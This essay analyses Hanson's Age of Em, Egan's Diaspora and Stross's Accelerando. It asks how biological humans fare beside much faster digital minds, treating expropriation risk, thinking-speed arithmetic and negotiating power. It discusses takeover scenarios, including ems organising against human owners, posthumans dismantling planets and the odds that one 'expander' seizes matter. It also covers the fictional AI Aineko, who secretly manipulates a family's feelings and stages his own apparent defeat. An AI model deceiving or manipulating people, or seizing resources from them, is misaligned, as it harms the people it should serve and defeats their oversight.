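Caplan's main objection is that ems live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he argues, the chance per human year is around 40%.

To reach 40%, Caplan needs about a hundred generations of ems in a human year. A typical em experiences about a thousand subjective years in that time, so each generation would last only ten. If a generation is a full career of about a subjective century, there are twelve in a human year and the risk falls to about 6%. The 0.5% risk per generation is also only an illustration, and the calculation keeps it constant, although a custom that has lasted for centuries may be harder to overturn than a new one. Caplan has still found a real weakness, because the comparison with today's pensioners rests on a few generations of experience,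 while Hanson needs the custom to last a thousand em years to protect humans for one human year.

Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could give. He had written of "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry. Caplan then asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why, but Hanson's reply does not settle that.

Caplan doesn't expect the massacre himself. He thinks employers would copy the most docile and hard-working people they could find, so ems would pose no serious threat, and humans would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", like shareholders. When a commenter made a similar point, Hanson asked how much control shareholders really have over public companies. He also thinks ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, who think for themselves and take the initiative.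 Ems like that would be valuable workers but also good at organising against absentee owners. Human safety therefore depends partly on whether the most profitable minds to copy are also obedient.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised a different worry. In *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), he says he really liked the book but doubts that ems would stay recognisably human. Hanson quotes him at length in *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias). Alexander expects employers to remove whatever distracts ems from work, such as sexual desire, until they are cogs in what the philosopher Nick Land calls the Ascended Economy. In that economy, efficiency gradually eliminates humans as workers, then as investors and consumers.

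If Alexander is right, both of Hanson's reasons for hope weaken. An em interested only in its task is unlikely to keep up friendships with humans, and humans who no longer matter as investors have lost the role that was supposed to protect them. Hanson replied that breaks, wandering thoughts and love all help people work well, so competition would not simply remove them. This is plausible for early ems, whose makers barely understand the brains they have copied, but less so for later ones. The reply also doesn't address the loss of human investors. Hanson adds that he isn't trying to offer long-term assurances.

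### A separate polity or a district?

Heat and rent are enough to keep humans out of an em city without any law, but Hanson recommends against legal separation. His policy advice includes mixing em and human institutions, because his argument about property works only if attacking human owners would damage something that ems need.

An em city nevertheless looks like a separate polity. Hanson calls the cities city-states and discusses their rulers, voting systems and wars. The most natural reading is that each city governs itself but shares courts, contracts and financial markets with the humans outside. Anna would then be like a foreign investor. Foreign investors often do well, but they are also an easy target. In 1938, for example, Mexico took over foreign oil companies without abolishing private property for Mexicans. Anna's safety depends more on goodwill as an em city's law diverges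 from the law that protects her.

Humans and ems also might not share a legal system. In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan argued that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not treat them as human either, and that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. Hanson does not rule slavery out, but he sees no good reason to expect it for most ems, since low wages would leave little profit in owning them.

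This dispute matters for humans too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law would trap humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disempowering the other, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would suffer heavy losses. Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can, so that both sides would have more to lose from a war. If the same reasoning applies to ems, enslaving them would remove one of their main reasons to respect human property. But trade may protect Hanson's humans less well than it protects a working population, because they have little to offer except their capital and land.

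### A year or two

Wars between em cities could ruin humans even if nobody set out to rob them. Hanson expects fewer small wars than today but more big ones, and he says that instability in em civilisation would limit the lifespans of both humans and slow-running retired ems. Both live so slowly compared with working ems that they would have to survive many crises in what seems to them a short time.

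Hanson is also cautious about the scenario as a whole. He puts the chance of events unfolding exactly as he describes at much less than one in a thousand, but expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures that meet his key assumptions. Anders Sandberg, who has worked on brain emulation, quotes these odds in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* and warns that the em era may soon develop into something far more radical. Hanson says the fate of humans is harder to predict because they are marginal to the em world.

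His values may also explain why he spends so little of the book on biological humans. When Caplan asked him to rate possible futures from 0 to 10, in another Econlib post (2016), Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, 5 to reaching the em era, and 4.9 to reaching it but with biological humans going extinct a year later. Caplan was appalled that he could treat human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. The ratings show that he could regard the em era as a success even if biological humans did not survive it, though they are not predictions.

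Hanson's forecast for humans is still fairly hopeful. He expects them to be rich and to get richer fast, and probably to survive the em era, which lasts only a year or two, and keep much of their property. But he told Caplan that even if they do survive it, he can say little about what might happen afterwards.

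## What does a large difference in thinking speed do to dealings between neighbours?

Caplan's objection to Hanson depends on speed, because a custom that protects humans for one year has to last about a thousand years among the ems. Even in peaceful dealings, two populations whose minds run at very different speeds will find it hard to hold an ordinary conversation, and the faster one will always have had more time to think about what to say next.

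### The arithmetic

Polis citizens experience about 800 hours for every hour on the clock, so an hour's talk with a flesher lasts about 33 subjective days for a citizen who stays at full speed, and a five-second sentence lasts more than an hour. The four days' warning of the gamma-ray burst amounts to nearly nine subjective years inside a polis.

The heading of Egan's opening chapter provides a check on the figure of 800, because it gives the same moment as both 15 May 2975 and 23,387,025,000,000 tau (subjective seconds) in Coalition Standard Time. About 741,000 subjective years had therefore passed in the 910 calendar years since the count began, a ratio of roughly 814. This is an average, and each tau takes less real time when the polises upgrade their hardware, so the ratio in 2975 could be higher. Inoshiro equates three hundred thousand years with ten thousand teratau (a teratau is a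 trillion tau), which implies a ratio of about 1,060. A ratio of 800 would give about 7,600 teratau, and Inoshiro is probably rounding.

In its citizens' subjective time, the Coalition is more than twice as old as *Homo sapiens*. Konishi creates a citizen without parents, like Yatima, about once every teratau. Citizens at full speed wait 32,000 subjective years between these births, while a flesher with a present-day lifespan could be alive for two of them. If a flesher's grandmother had made an agreement with the citizens eighty years ago, they would have kept it for 64,000 subjective years.

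Thinking speed also changes what is worth watching. Yatima finds the savanna dull because even a lion charging at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than two centimetres in a tau. An asteroid passing at 20 kilometres a second moves 25 metres in the same time. Citizens can therefore enjoy watching the gleisners work on an asteroid without slowing their thinking, but they have to slow down to follow a flesher's movements.

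### Why fast minds live close together

In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson says ems could run at anything from a million times slower than humans to a million times faster, and would typically run 1,000 times faster. A later chapter, *Scales*, gives physical grounds for the upper figure. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits can switch more than ten billion times in that time. If a program needed 10,000 of those cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulated brain would run about a million times faster than the original. Nobody knows how many cycles it would need, and Hanson accepts that energy and cooling could keep the top speed lower.

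Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, as a compromise. Slower workers would find their jobs changing too soon, and faster ones would have trouble talking across a city. At the typical speed, a career of a subjective century takes 36 or 37 days, about as long as the em economy takes to double, so most ems can finish a career without much retraining. The cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so one em at a million times human speed costs as much as a thousand typical ems. In another chapter, *Variations*, Hanson puts the common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 and thinks it may slowly decline as cities spread.

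The career half of this argument depends on the monthly doubling time that Caplan disputes. If the economy grew by 10% a year instead, it would double about every seven years, and an r of 14 would be enough to fit a century-long career into one doubling. Ems might still want to run faster, for example to beat a competitor to a new product.

The distance limit follows from the speed of light, c. If a mind will tolerate a subjective delay of D before it gets a reply, the other party can be no further away than:

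distance = c × D ÷ (2 × r)

The factor of two accounts for the signal's round trip. Suppose D is a tenth of a second, short enough for a conversation to feel natural. At r = 1,000, that is a ten-thousandth of a second on the clock. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the other party can be up to 15 kilometres away, which is the distance Hanson gives on his website for *The Age of Em*. By the same rule, two humans could be up to 15,000 kilometres apart. Two ems running at a million times human speed could be at most 15 metres apart, so they would more or less have to share a building.

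The engineer Keith Henson, whom Hanson quotes in *Henson On Ems*, asks how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up into smaller units. He thinks the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would face much shorter subjective delays than the Romans did. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which they would experience as a little over two minutes. That is too slow for casual conversation but fast enough for government. At a million times human speed, the same exchange would take a day and a half of subjective time.

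The Coalition of Polises extends across the Solar System, so its delays are worse. Even when Mars is closest to the Earth, a reply takes about six minutes, or more than three subjective days for a citizen. Before becoming self-aware, Yatima skips from a dust storm on Mars to a satellite's record of a comet at Uranus. An answer from Uranus would take about five hours, or more than five subjective months, so these images almost certainly come from copies stored much nearer to Siberia. Citizens this far apart can share a library and exchange letters, but they cannot attend the same meeting unless some send copies or slow down.

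Slower minds are better suited to open space. A seven-month voyage to Mars would feel like nearly six centuries to a typical em, and Hanson says this is why the em era happens on Earth. An em could pause for the trip, as most of Carter-Zimmerman's citizens do on their way to the stars, but after a return journey it would find that the inhabitants of its city had lived through more than a thousand years. The gleisners, who think at human speed (r = 1), are at home in the asteroid belt. In both Hanson's and Egan's books, the fast population lives in a small number of dense places and slower ones have most of the room.

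### Speed and status

Ems who often talk to each other gain from running at the same speed. Hanson therefore expects them to settle at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below, and he thinks cities may split into regions for different speeds. Each speed would develop its own culture, which ems from elsewhere might visit for an exotic holiday. The typical em would run somewhat more than 512 times as fast as a biological human, or a little over three of these steps.

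Hanson also expects speed to mark status. His blog post *Fast Em Bosses* argues that the more important a negotiation is, the more an em gains from out-thinking the other side, so leaders would run faster than their staff. One very fast em might fill the top thousand management roles in a large organisation, and the managers below would speed up temporarily to meet this boss. These managers might have to let the boss read their emotions directly from their hardware, while the boss's feelings stayed hidden. Fast ems would also hear news first and tend to be richer.

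Slow ems would tend to be poor or retired. Hanson thinks they would seem close to death, because an em running at a millionth of human speed would experience only about one minute of a two-year em era. The slowest ems might run slower still. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving an em's speed halves the cost of computing its thoughts but not the cost of storing its memories, so below a certain speed there is little more to save. Hanson's middle estimate for that speed was one ten-billionth of a human's, at which an em running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

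Biological humans would be much faster than these retirees, but far slower than anyone with influence. An em could probably slow down for an afternoon with a human without losing status, since Hanson thinks status may depend on the usual speed of an em's clan, meaning all the copies of one original person. But he also expects ems who often talk to humans to usually run near human speed. If he is right on both points, the ems who understood humans best would have little say in how em cities treated humans.

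Voting rights might depend on speed too. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, presumably because a candidate could run a million ems at a thousandth of human speed for the price of one typical em. He suggests weighting votes by speed instead. Under that rule, eight billion humans voting alongside ten billion typical ems would have less than 0.1% of the vote.

Hanson's ranking relies on today's signs of status and on speed being expensive. The slow-thinking citizens of Lokhande, in *Diaspora*, chose their pace, and nothing suggests that they are too poor to think faster. Where everyone can afford to run at full speed, thinking slowly may reflect a person's tastes more than their rank.

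### Uploads slower than humans

In Egan's earlier novel *Permutation City* (1994), uploads, called Copies, think more slowly than biological people because computing power is scarce. According to Farnell's *Attempting Immortality* (2000), even the wealthiest Copies run seventeen times slower than normal, while poorer ones end up in the "slow clubs". At an r of one seventeenth, a Copy experiences a calendar year as about three weeks, and would have 23 minutes to follow a stock exchange's trading day of six and a half hours.

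The wealthy Copies are powerful but vulnerable. Trust funds own the computers they run on, but no country gives Copies legal rights, so they have to keep watching an outside world that moves much faster than they do. A human rival has seventeen hours to plan for every hour a Copy has to respond.

Poor Copies buy computing power on a global exchange that sells it to the highest bidder. Their minds are moved to wherever in the world computing power is cheapest, and when they can't afford any, they stay frozen until the price falls. A very slow Copy is hard to employ, and without wages it can't buy the speed that would make it employable. At a Slow Club, everyone agrees to match the slowest person present so that they can talk, but the faster members lose touch with the outside world a little more each time they go.

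Peer, a Copy with little money, gives up on the outside world and lives in surroundings of his own design. Farnell explains that the rate at which a computer runs Peer then no longer matters to him. Even one instruction per thousand years would feel the same, because nothing he cares about runs any faster. Peer avoids the speed problem by ending his dealings with the outside world, but he still depends on hardware there, which he no longer watches.

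*Permutation City* and *The Age of Em* could describe an earlier and a later stage of the same technology. Hanson expects the first ems to run near human speed, then become much faster early on. If uploads started slower than humans and sped up gradually, both sides would think at about the same pace for a time. That would be the easiest time to agree on terms and check each other's claims, though it might not last long.

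| Mind | Speed ratio r | One clock hour feels like | A five-second pause feels like | Furthest partner for a reply within 0.1 subjective seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthiest Copies in *Permutation City* | 1/17 | 3.5 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 255,000 km |
| Biological humans; gleisners | 1 | 1 hour | 5 seconds | 15,000 km |
| Polis citizens | 800 | 33 days | 67 minutes | 19 km |
| Typical ems | 1,000 | 42 days | 83 minutes | 15 km |
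| Fastest ems in Hanson's main range | 1,000,000 | 114 years | 58 days | 15 m |

### Ways to bridge the gap

The simplest remedy is for the faster party to slow down. Citizens in *Diaspora* call this "rushing", presumably because everything outside then seems to rush past. Yatima and Inoshiro do it when they visit Atlanta in borrowed gleisner bodies. An em would also have to slow down to use a human-sized body comfortably, because the body that feels natural at 1,000 times human speed is about two millimetres tall. Only the visitors lose out. For every day they spend in Atlanta, more than two years pass for their friends in Konishi, which may be one reason why so few citizens go. Their hosts get an ordinary conversation, but with visitors who have fallen behind the rest of their polis.

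The gleisners avoid that by living at flesher speed all the time, as does everyone they know. They think the citizens have become too remote and wrapped up in themselves. Their choice leaves them much less time to think, since a citizen can live through 8,000 years in a gleisner's decade. It also helps their relations with the fleshers less than it might, because most gleisners are in the asteroid belt, where a reply from the Earth takes at least a quarter of an hour, too long for a chat. The citizens under Siberia are close enough to chat with the fleshers but think too fast.

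A digital mind can also send a copy and carry on with its own life. In the chapter "Router" of Stross's *Accelerando*, Amber's partner Pierre detaches "a couple of ghosts", or copies of himself, to look out for new arrivals while he goes back to repairing the ship's sail. Aineko, an artificial cat, talks to Pierre in one virtual room and to Amber in another. An em's delegate at human speed would cost a thousandth as much to run as the original. Most of the burden falls on the delegate, which may end after the meeting or live on having missed a good part of its own life.

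It is less clear what a delegate can promise. In a one-hour meeting the copy ages by an hour and the original by six weeks, so the original may have changed its mind before the copy finishes explaining its position. Ambassadors before the telegraph also had instructions that went out of date, but they and their kings aged at the same rate. Responsibility is also hard to settle. While one Amber is aboard the ship, opponents in a lawsuit subpoena another instance of her back home. Hanson's ems have a workable answer, since a clan is legally liable for what its members do, but this would help a human only if the human could enforce a judgment against the clan.

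A delegate can lose touch even when it thinks at a normal speed. The uploads on Amber's ship think at a normal speed, but the ship's motion slows their clocks, so two million seconds on board correspond to five or six million at home. That gap is tiny by the standards of a polis, yet Stross writes that, on a linear extrapolation, civilisation will have changed as much by the time they return as it did in the previous fifty thousand years. The speed ratio compares only the clocks of individual minds, and a society can also do more in a year if it contains many more minds, or much cleverer ones.

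In Banks's novels, a Mind that runs an Orbital can talk to a great many residents at once, often through human-looking bodies called avatars, while it also looks after the habitat. It doesn't need to send anyone away or slow down. A mind running at a million times human speed could give a million people in turn the attention of an ordinary listener, and none of them would notice a gap. These conversations take very little of the Mind's capacity, so a lonely or tedious person can have as much company as they want. But although the Mind matches the person's pace, they are not on equal terms, because the person can't know what the rest of the Mind is doing or what it has already decided about them.

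Another remedy Hanson describes for ems is to move the slower party temporarily to faster hardware. This works well for managers meeting a boss, and somebody only has to pay for the extra computing. A biological human would have to upload first, and for the fleshers of *Diaspora* that would mean joining the people they had come to negotiate with.

### Time to prepare

Even if the faster side slows down for a conversation, it can still think at full speed between meetings, or during them if its delegate can call home. A typical em has about 83 minutes to think while a human pauses for five seconds, and more than a year while the human sleeps for nine hours. The fastest ems could fit a year into a pause of about half a minute. A human who won every argument on the first day of a negotiation could therefore face opponents on the second day who had spent a year on their reply.

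That year would be very useful for drafting a contract, because an em could test every clause for loopholes. It would be much less useful for winning a stranger's trust, because the em would still have known the person for only one day. A fast mind can learn how a slow one reacts only as quickly as the slow one reacts. The human would lose this protection if the ems had a scan of the human's brain, because they could run the copy at their own speed and practise on it. Hanson's ems already fear the theft of their minds partly because a thief could learn their secrets, and a human who had made a backup would have the same reason to guard it.

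Humans could protect themselves by insisting that an envoy run at human speed on a computer they control, with no link to the outside until the talks end. The envoy would arrive well prepared but could not get a year's advice overnight. But to check that the computer was sealed, the humans would need to understand its hardware about as well as the ems do. Rich humans like those Hanson describes could instead hire ems to read the contracts and argue back at full speed. They would have to trust these lawyers, who would have worked for years in a world their clients could not follow.

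## Why do humans lose the Solar System in Stross's Accelerando?

Humans lose the Solar System in *Accelerando* because posthumans turn its planets into computers. Within about forty years, Earth is the only planet left intact inside Jupiter's orbit. Nobody declares war on the humans, who lose control of the economy first and then their land. Hanson's ems and Egan's citizens, by contrast, leave biological humans alone largely because they have little use for the land humans live on.

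### From Jupiter to Saturn

Stross measures the change by computing power. Early this century, newborn brains and newly made chips add about equal amounts of computing power each day. By the 2030s, machines do about a hundred thousand times as much computing as all human brains together. In the 2040s, when the first planets are dismantled, they do about a hundred trillion times as much. Eight out of ten people take part, doing much of their thinking in external hardware. The other two billion or so stay on Earth in walled enclaves. So little news reaches them from the new computers that they mistake the acceleration for a collapse.

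Amber Macx prospers in these decades. She reaches Jupiter in her early teens, on a ship whose passengers are mostly runaways, and starts an automated factory that spreads across the moons and makes her queen of a small state, the Ring Imperium. Cables anchored to the moon Amalthea sweep through Jupiter's magnetic field and generate power for a bank of lasers. The lasers push a starship carrying Amber's uploaded copy and her friends towards an alien communications device called a router, three light-years away. The minds of the inner system want those aboard to speak to the aliens for them, so they negotiate with Amber for access.

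The Imperium prospers while it owns something the posthumans want. Then the lasers shut down without warning and strand the crew. By the time they get home, the Imperium is gone, and Amber's copy becomes a private citizen among the refugees at Saturn.

The Vile Offspring, who now hold the inner system, want raw material for computronium, which is matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible. They place it in nested shells around the Sun, where it can use most of the Sun's light. The finished shells form a Matrioshka brain, named after the Russian dolls. One politician says the Vile Offspring were never really human, though their name suggests children who turned out badly. Some may descend from companies that became self-aware in the 2050s and began to prey on each other.

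| Period | Inner planets | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2030s | Intact | About nine billion, nearly all on Earth; a few around Jupiter |
| 2040s | Mercury goes first, with Venus next in line | About ten billion, of whom two billion are mostly unmodified |
| 2050s | Venus is a cloud of debris | Billions on Earth refuse to upload |
| 2070s | Mars and the Moon are coming apart too | About eleven billion "in various states of life and undeath" |
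| 2080s | Only Earth is untransformed | Most of those with bodies are on Earth; six million are at Saturn |
| About two centuries later | Earth is gone | Scattered across a hundred light-years |

A rough calculation explains the order. If the Sun's whole output went into lifting a planet's matter out of its own gravity, dismantling the Earth would take about a week, Saturn 18 years and Jupiter 170 years. The Earth also holds about half of the rocky matter inside Jupiter's orbit. By sparing it, the Vile Offspring would give up half of the matter that is easiest to extract, whereas the citizens of *Diaspora* need so little hardware that they lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth intact.

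The Vile Offspring don't kill everyone on the surface outright. Space elevators lift material off the Earth and fling it towards the outer system. Refugees on Saturn have the Boston Museum of Science, which someone shipped out to save it from demolition, and a complete copy of Brussels. But the unfinished shells already block so much sunlight that the Earth's plants are dying, so the people who stay will run out of food before they lose the ground they live on.

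### Economics 2.0

By the 2070s, a system called Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism. Money puts one step between the things people exchange, as when someone sells an hour of work and buys bread with the money. A financial option adds more steps because its value depends on the price of something else. As Stross describes it, Economics 2.0 replaces both money and options with a framework based on what all the participants want and how each would experience the result.

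Such a deal need not have a price that an outsider could understand. To take part, a mind would have to express its desires in a form that others could use in their calculations, and calculate with theirs in turn, at the speed of the market. No unmodified human can do either. The handbook that Saturn's cities give to newcomers warns that true participation requires "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Its list of things that are legal but stupid includes sending bank details to the son of a Nigerian minister and making contracts with anyone who uses the system.

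Humans are in danger partly because they calculate slowly, but also because posthumans can predict them. A buyer can usually bargain because the seller doesn't know the most they would pay. In the last chapter, a reconstruction of Manfred's ex-wife Pamela explains that a posthuman can accurately simulate a human mind, including its inner states. A seller who can do that knows the buyer's limit and which argument would raise it. Economics 2.0 is also dangerous for minds clever enough to take part in it. Amber's starship brings home an alien program called the Slug, something between a stock market bubble and a confidence trick, which gets loose in the system and forces it into an arms race.

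In *Accelerando*, the most productive minds stop using the economy in which humans own shares. Humans and posthumans no longer share the institutions that protect Hanson's retired humans, and the humans' shares lose value even though nobody steals them.

The humans at Saturn are still very rich by present standards. Food, housing, monster trucks and a basic set of brain implants are free. But the handbook calls the place a poverty-stricken backwater compared with its neighbours, and most newcomers have no skills anyone would pay for.

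### The resimulated dead

Many of those newcomers believe they are people from history. The Vile Offspring estimate a dead person's genome from living relatives and use it, along with the person's writings, to search for a mind that would have produced the same writings. They run through the resulting person's life for their own purposes, then transmit the mind and the body plan to Saturn, where a group of charities owns the receivers and provides a body.

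Nobody asks the resimulated whether they want to exist or move to Saturn. Their memories have gaps, and according to the handbook, even their memory of dying is fabricated. They may legally use the original's name if that person is confirmed dead, but they can't claim the original's property. They can become citizens within about four hours by asking. They can vote and must serve on juries.

At first about a thousand refugees arrive each day. Amber expects eighty an hour by the time of the election, and worries that a quarter of the voters won't know what they are voting about. Then the rate jumps to about one a second, which would double a population of six million in ten weeks. Amber's campaign team has already found signs of tampering in the minds of some refugees, and another jump would leave too little time to check new arrivals before waking them.

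Someone suggests keeping the arrivals in storage. Amber objects that the next step would be to deny them the vote, which would create a permanent lower class. Saturn's constitution is based on the principle that less capable minds deserve consideration, and its humans need that principle because they are the less capable minds in the Solar System. Rita, a historian on the campaign, already thinks of the refugee reception as a set of concentration camps.

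A country that turns a refugee away sends them back to somewhere, often cruelly, but a person who exists only as a radio signal has nowhere to go back to. If Saturn switched off its receivers, the signal would be lost. It isn't obvious whether that would kill someone or only prevent a new life from starting. The handbook insists that the resimulated have never lived before, which seems to favour the second answer, but they have already lived through a simulated life by the time they arrive.

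A sender can therefore exploit the decency of Saturn's people without using force. Governments have used migrants to put pressure on their neighbours. In 1980, for example, Cuba opened the port of Mariel and about 125,000 people left for Florida within months. But Cuba had to find people who already existed, and most of them wanted to go, whereas the Vile Offspring can make as many people as they like.

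A waiting period before newcomers could vote would be a reasonable compromise, and most countries today require several years of residence before granting citizenship. A wait would stop a sender from deciding next month's election. But at one arrival a second, people without a vote would outnumber the voters in less than three months, so Amber's fear of a lower class is also realistic.

### The vote on Saturn

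Amber runs for the assembly as an accelerationista. Her faction wants an immediate, all-out effort to build a starship, because she thinks humans have at most a billion seconds (about 32 years) before the Vile Offspring come for Saturn. The conservative faction wants to stay as long as possible and then move gradually to the Kuiper belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune.

Her father, Manfred, thinks both plans are bad. Small colonies in the Kuiper belt would be half a light-year from anywhere, so nobody could escape if the neighbours decided to reinvent Stalinism. Uploads who left in a fleet would keep improving their own minds and machines, and he expects the cycle they fled to begin again within a couple of billion seconds of their arrival. He says humans carry "the seeds of a singularity" wherever they go, and would have to stop being human to get rid of them.

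He has a third plan, which doesn't fully answer his own objection. The uploaded lobsters from the first chapter now build starships. One of them, a three-kilometre ship that Manfred names Something Blue, will carry stored copies of people out of the system at a tenth of the speed of light. Other copies will travel through a router that the lobsters have fetched. In return, the lobsters ask for a map of the router network, so some of the humans must explore it.

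Amber sends six million partial copies of herself to canvass the voters in a campaign that lasts about three minutes, but she loses in a conservative landslide. About 80% of the population are resimulated people or older emigrants from Earth. Her son, Sirhan, wonders whether the Vile Offspring sent so many confused voters to keep Saturn from diverting resources away from them. He may be right, but old people who have already moved once have their own reasons to vote against moving again, and Amber's side asked newcomers to devote a planet's energy budget to escaping a danger they could barely understand.

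The losing side can leave anyway, because Manfred's plan doesn't need the planet's energy budget. Copying themselves makes leaving even easier. Sirhan decides to store one copy of himself, send another exploring and have a third settle down. But the people who see the danger are withdrawing from a democracy that has just decided to ignore it. Rita thinks of all the people they will leave behind. The novel doesn't follow those people, but by the final chapter the Solar System is closed to anyone with a biological body.

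### Poor, safe and in the dark

The refugees settle around brown dwarfs, objects too light to shine by fusing ordinary hydrogen. They strip the cold planets for material, build spinning cylinders full of air, and use wormholes taken from alien routers as doors between habitats light-years apart. Sirhan and Rita's house has rooms in several places. Stross describes a society with little experience of scarcity, which meets newcomers' basic needs because refusing to would be close to murder.

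Manfred wakes there after a long time in storage and finds it magnificent but also "a shanty town". The human polities take no part in the posthuman economy and can barely follow what the Vile Offspring do. A cool brown dwarf gives off roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's light, so fifty of them give off about a two-thousandth of it. The humans also have nuclear fuel, but they have plainly settled in territory that nobody richer wanted, much as many displaced peoples have ended up in deserts and mountains.

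The humans' safety depends on the Vile Offspring staying at home, and Manfred thinks limited bandwidth keeps them there. An interstellar link could carry only a tiny fraction of the data that a posthuman near the Sun exchanges with the minds around it. Amber's ship ran a few dozen people on about a kilogram of hardware. At that density, a ship would need tens of millions of tonnes of hardware to run a mind a trillion times as complex as a human's. Better hardware would reduce the weight, but the traveller would still fall behind the minds at home, the fastest of which live through billions of subjective years during a single starship voyage.

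A commenter on a 2025 LessWrong forum post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, gives the economic version of this explanation. Economics 2.0 changes so fast that leaving it even briefly would be close to suicide. A probe to another star could never pay for itself, because the economy would have changed a billion times before the probe arrived.

Staying at home is also dangerous. Space is full of dead Matrioshka brains. Amber's crew reach one through the router, and it has decayed so badly that nobody maintains the entrance. Stross attributes the deaths to "informational collapse" without explaining the mechanism, but the Slug suggests one. In an economy of minds that can exploit each other's inner workings, a successful swindle may spread to everyone connected, and everyone has to be connected to compete. Such a civilisation has the same weakness as the fleshers of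 *Diaspora*, in that all of it is in one place when disaster comes, whereas the less intelligent refugees are free to spread out.

### Aineko comes back

Distance doesn't protect the Macx family from Aineko, the posthuman who knows them best. He began as Manfred's robot cat, and the family upgraded him until he could outthink them all. He ran the executive branch of Sirhan's city on Saturn, negotiated for the first habitats around the brown dwarfs, and then vanished into the router network. In the last chapter he walks into New Japan and demands a copy of Manfred.

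Aineko has received a message, supposedly from another Manfred far away, and suspects a trap. He proposes to run a fresh copy of Manfred in a sealed program together with the message. The program will give him a single bit, yes or no, and then he will destroy both the program and the copy. Manfred asks whether Aineko could save the copy if the answer is yes. Aineko says that this would give the copy a reason to lie and could give an attack hidden in the message a way out.

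The humans have no comparable defence against Aineko. They argue with him face to face, in a city whose systems give him enough authority to freeze a child's limbs. He tells Manfred and Pamela that their memories are genuine but that he manipulated their feelings, and that he broke up their marriage because Manfred worked less when he was content. Then Manni, Manfred's young clone, kills Aineko's cat body. Manfred concludes that Aineko provoked the attack so that the family would feel they had got rid of him.

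Aineko has this power because of information he already had before he left. For years he had access to the devices that store the family's memories, and he carries detailed models of its members wherever he goes, so he doesn't need to watch or contact them while he is away. He says he can't just steal a copy of Manfred from the temple that stores copies of the dead. Manfred believes the cat tells the truth only when it suits him, so this is weak evidence. If it is true, a colony might protect its people by locking up their recorded minds, but only if it did so before a superior mind had read them.

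### A catastrophe or a "reasonably nice" outcome?

*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* recommends the novel to people who expect powerful AI to arrive gradually, with many competing powers and defensive technology good enough to keep any one of them from taking over. The post's author knows of few stories that follow such a world past the point where humans can understand it. In *Accelerando*, people survive, raise children and live comfortably for at least two centuries.

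A commenter signing as Charlie Stross rejects the cheerful reading, calling the book "a lot less optimistic" and saying that most of humanity is dead by chapter 8. The commenter also says that Aineko is the narrator, and that the survivors in the last chapter are simulations Aineko runs for his own purposes. On this account, human polities don't thrive; Aineko only imagines them, in enough detail that the people inside think they are real.

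The novel gives this some support, since Aineko has rebuilt Pamela from memory and the characters wonder whether their past is real. But nothing in the last chapter requires it, and the claim about chapter 8 fits the text badly. In that chapter, the narrator puts the human population at six billion, not counting copies and simulations, and says that most people with bodies still live on Earth. They are about to lose it, so "doomed" would be more accurate than "dead". Stross's explanation, given twenty years later, is good evidence of what he meant, but readers can't check it against anything he left out of the novel.

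The two sides disagree less than the post's title suggests. Its author also finds the story unrealistically optimistic and doubts that so many humans would survive, because even if most of the Vile Offspring had no interest in other stars, "it only takes one" posthuman that thinks differently.

### Why one expander could be enough

Suppose that a civilisation splits into N independent groups and that each has a probability p of trying to take over as much matter as it can reach. The probability that at least one of them tries is:

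chance of at least one expander = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In the 2070s, the Solar System of *Accelerando* contains about a thousand intelligent species besides humans. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an expander, the chance that at least one of them would is about 63%. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, that figure would be over 99.99%.

The restraint of the others doesn't help unless they are willing to stop the expander. If it begins with a thousandth of all the matter in use and doubles its holdings while everyone else stands still, after ten doublings it owns more than the rest combined. Its colonies will probably share its taste for expansion, since that is why they exist. Selection favours expanders, as in biology, because only they multiply, so what most successors want today may be a poor guide to who holds the galaxy later. Weak neighbours such as the refugees could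 lose their brown dwarfs to an expander that had nothing against them.

The formula treats the groups as independent, but Stross's posthumans are not. If bandwidth ties all of them to the Sun, a thousand species may stay there for the same reason, and the chance that any of them leaves could be tiny. The strength of the selection argument therefore depends on how much the successors vary.

Bandwidth doesn't seem to be a strong enough reason, however. Another comment under the post suggests how minds that care only about the near future could still profit from a distant star. One of them could hold a contract whose value depends on a slightly later contract, and so on, until the last contract gives ownership of the star. Each holder would need to look ahead only as far as the next sale, just as someone today can plant a slow-growing forest and sell it long before the trees are ready. The chain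 would need an economy that honoured old contracts through a billion changes to its own rules, which may be too much to expect of Economics 2.0. But an expander could also send out a simple machine that copies itself and never joins the economy. The post's author wonders why no group of pioneers would rather rule an empty system than live in the slums of a crowded one.

The novel contains expanders. The lobsters send ships out among the brown dwarfs. The humans spread across a hundred light-years in two or three centuries. If Manfred is right that they carry the seeds of another singularity, one of their colonies could produce the expander they fear. Far beyond the Milky Way, something appears to be mining the stars of a supercluster of galaxies. Manfred takes this as evidence that a civilisation like the Vile Offspring did leave its home system and spread.

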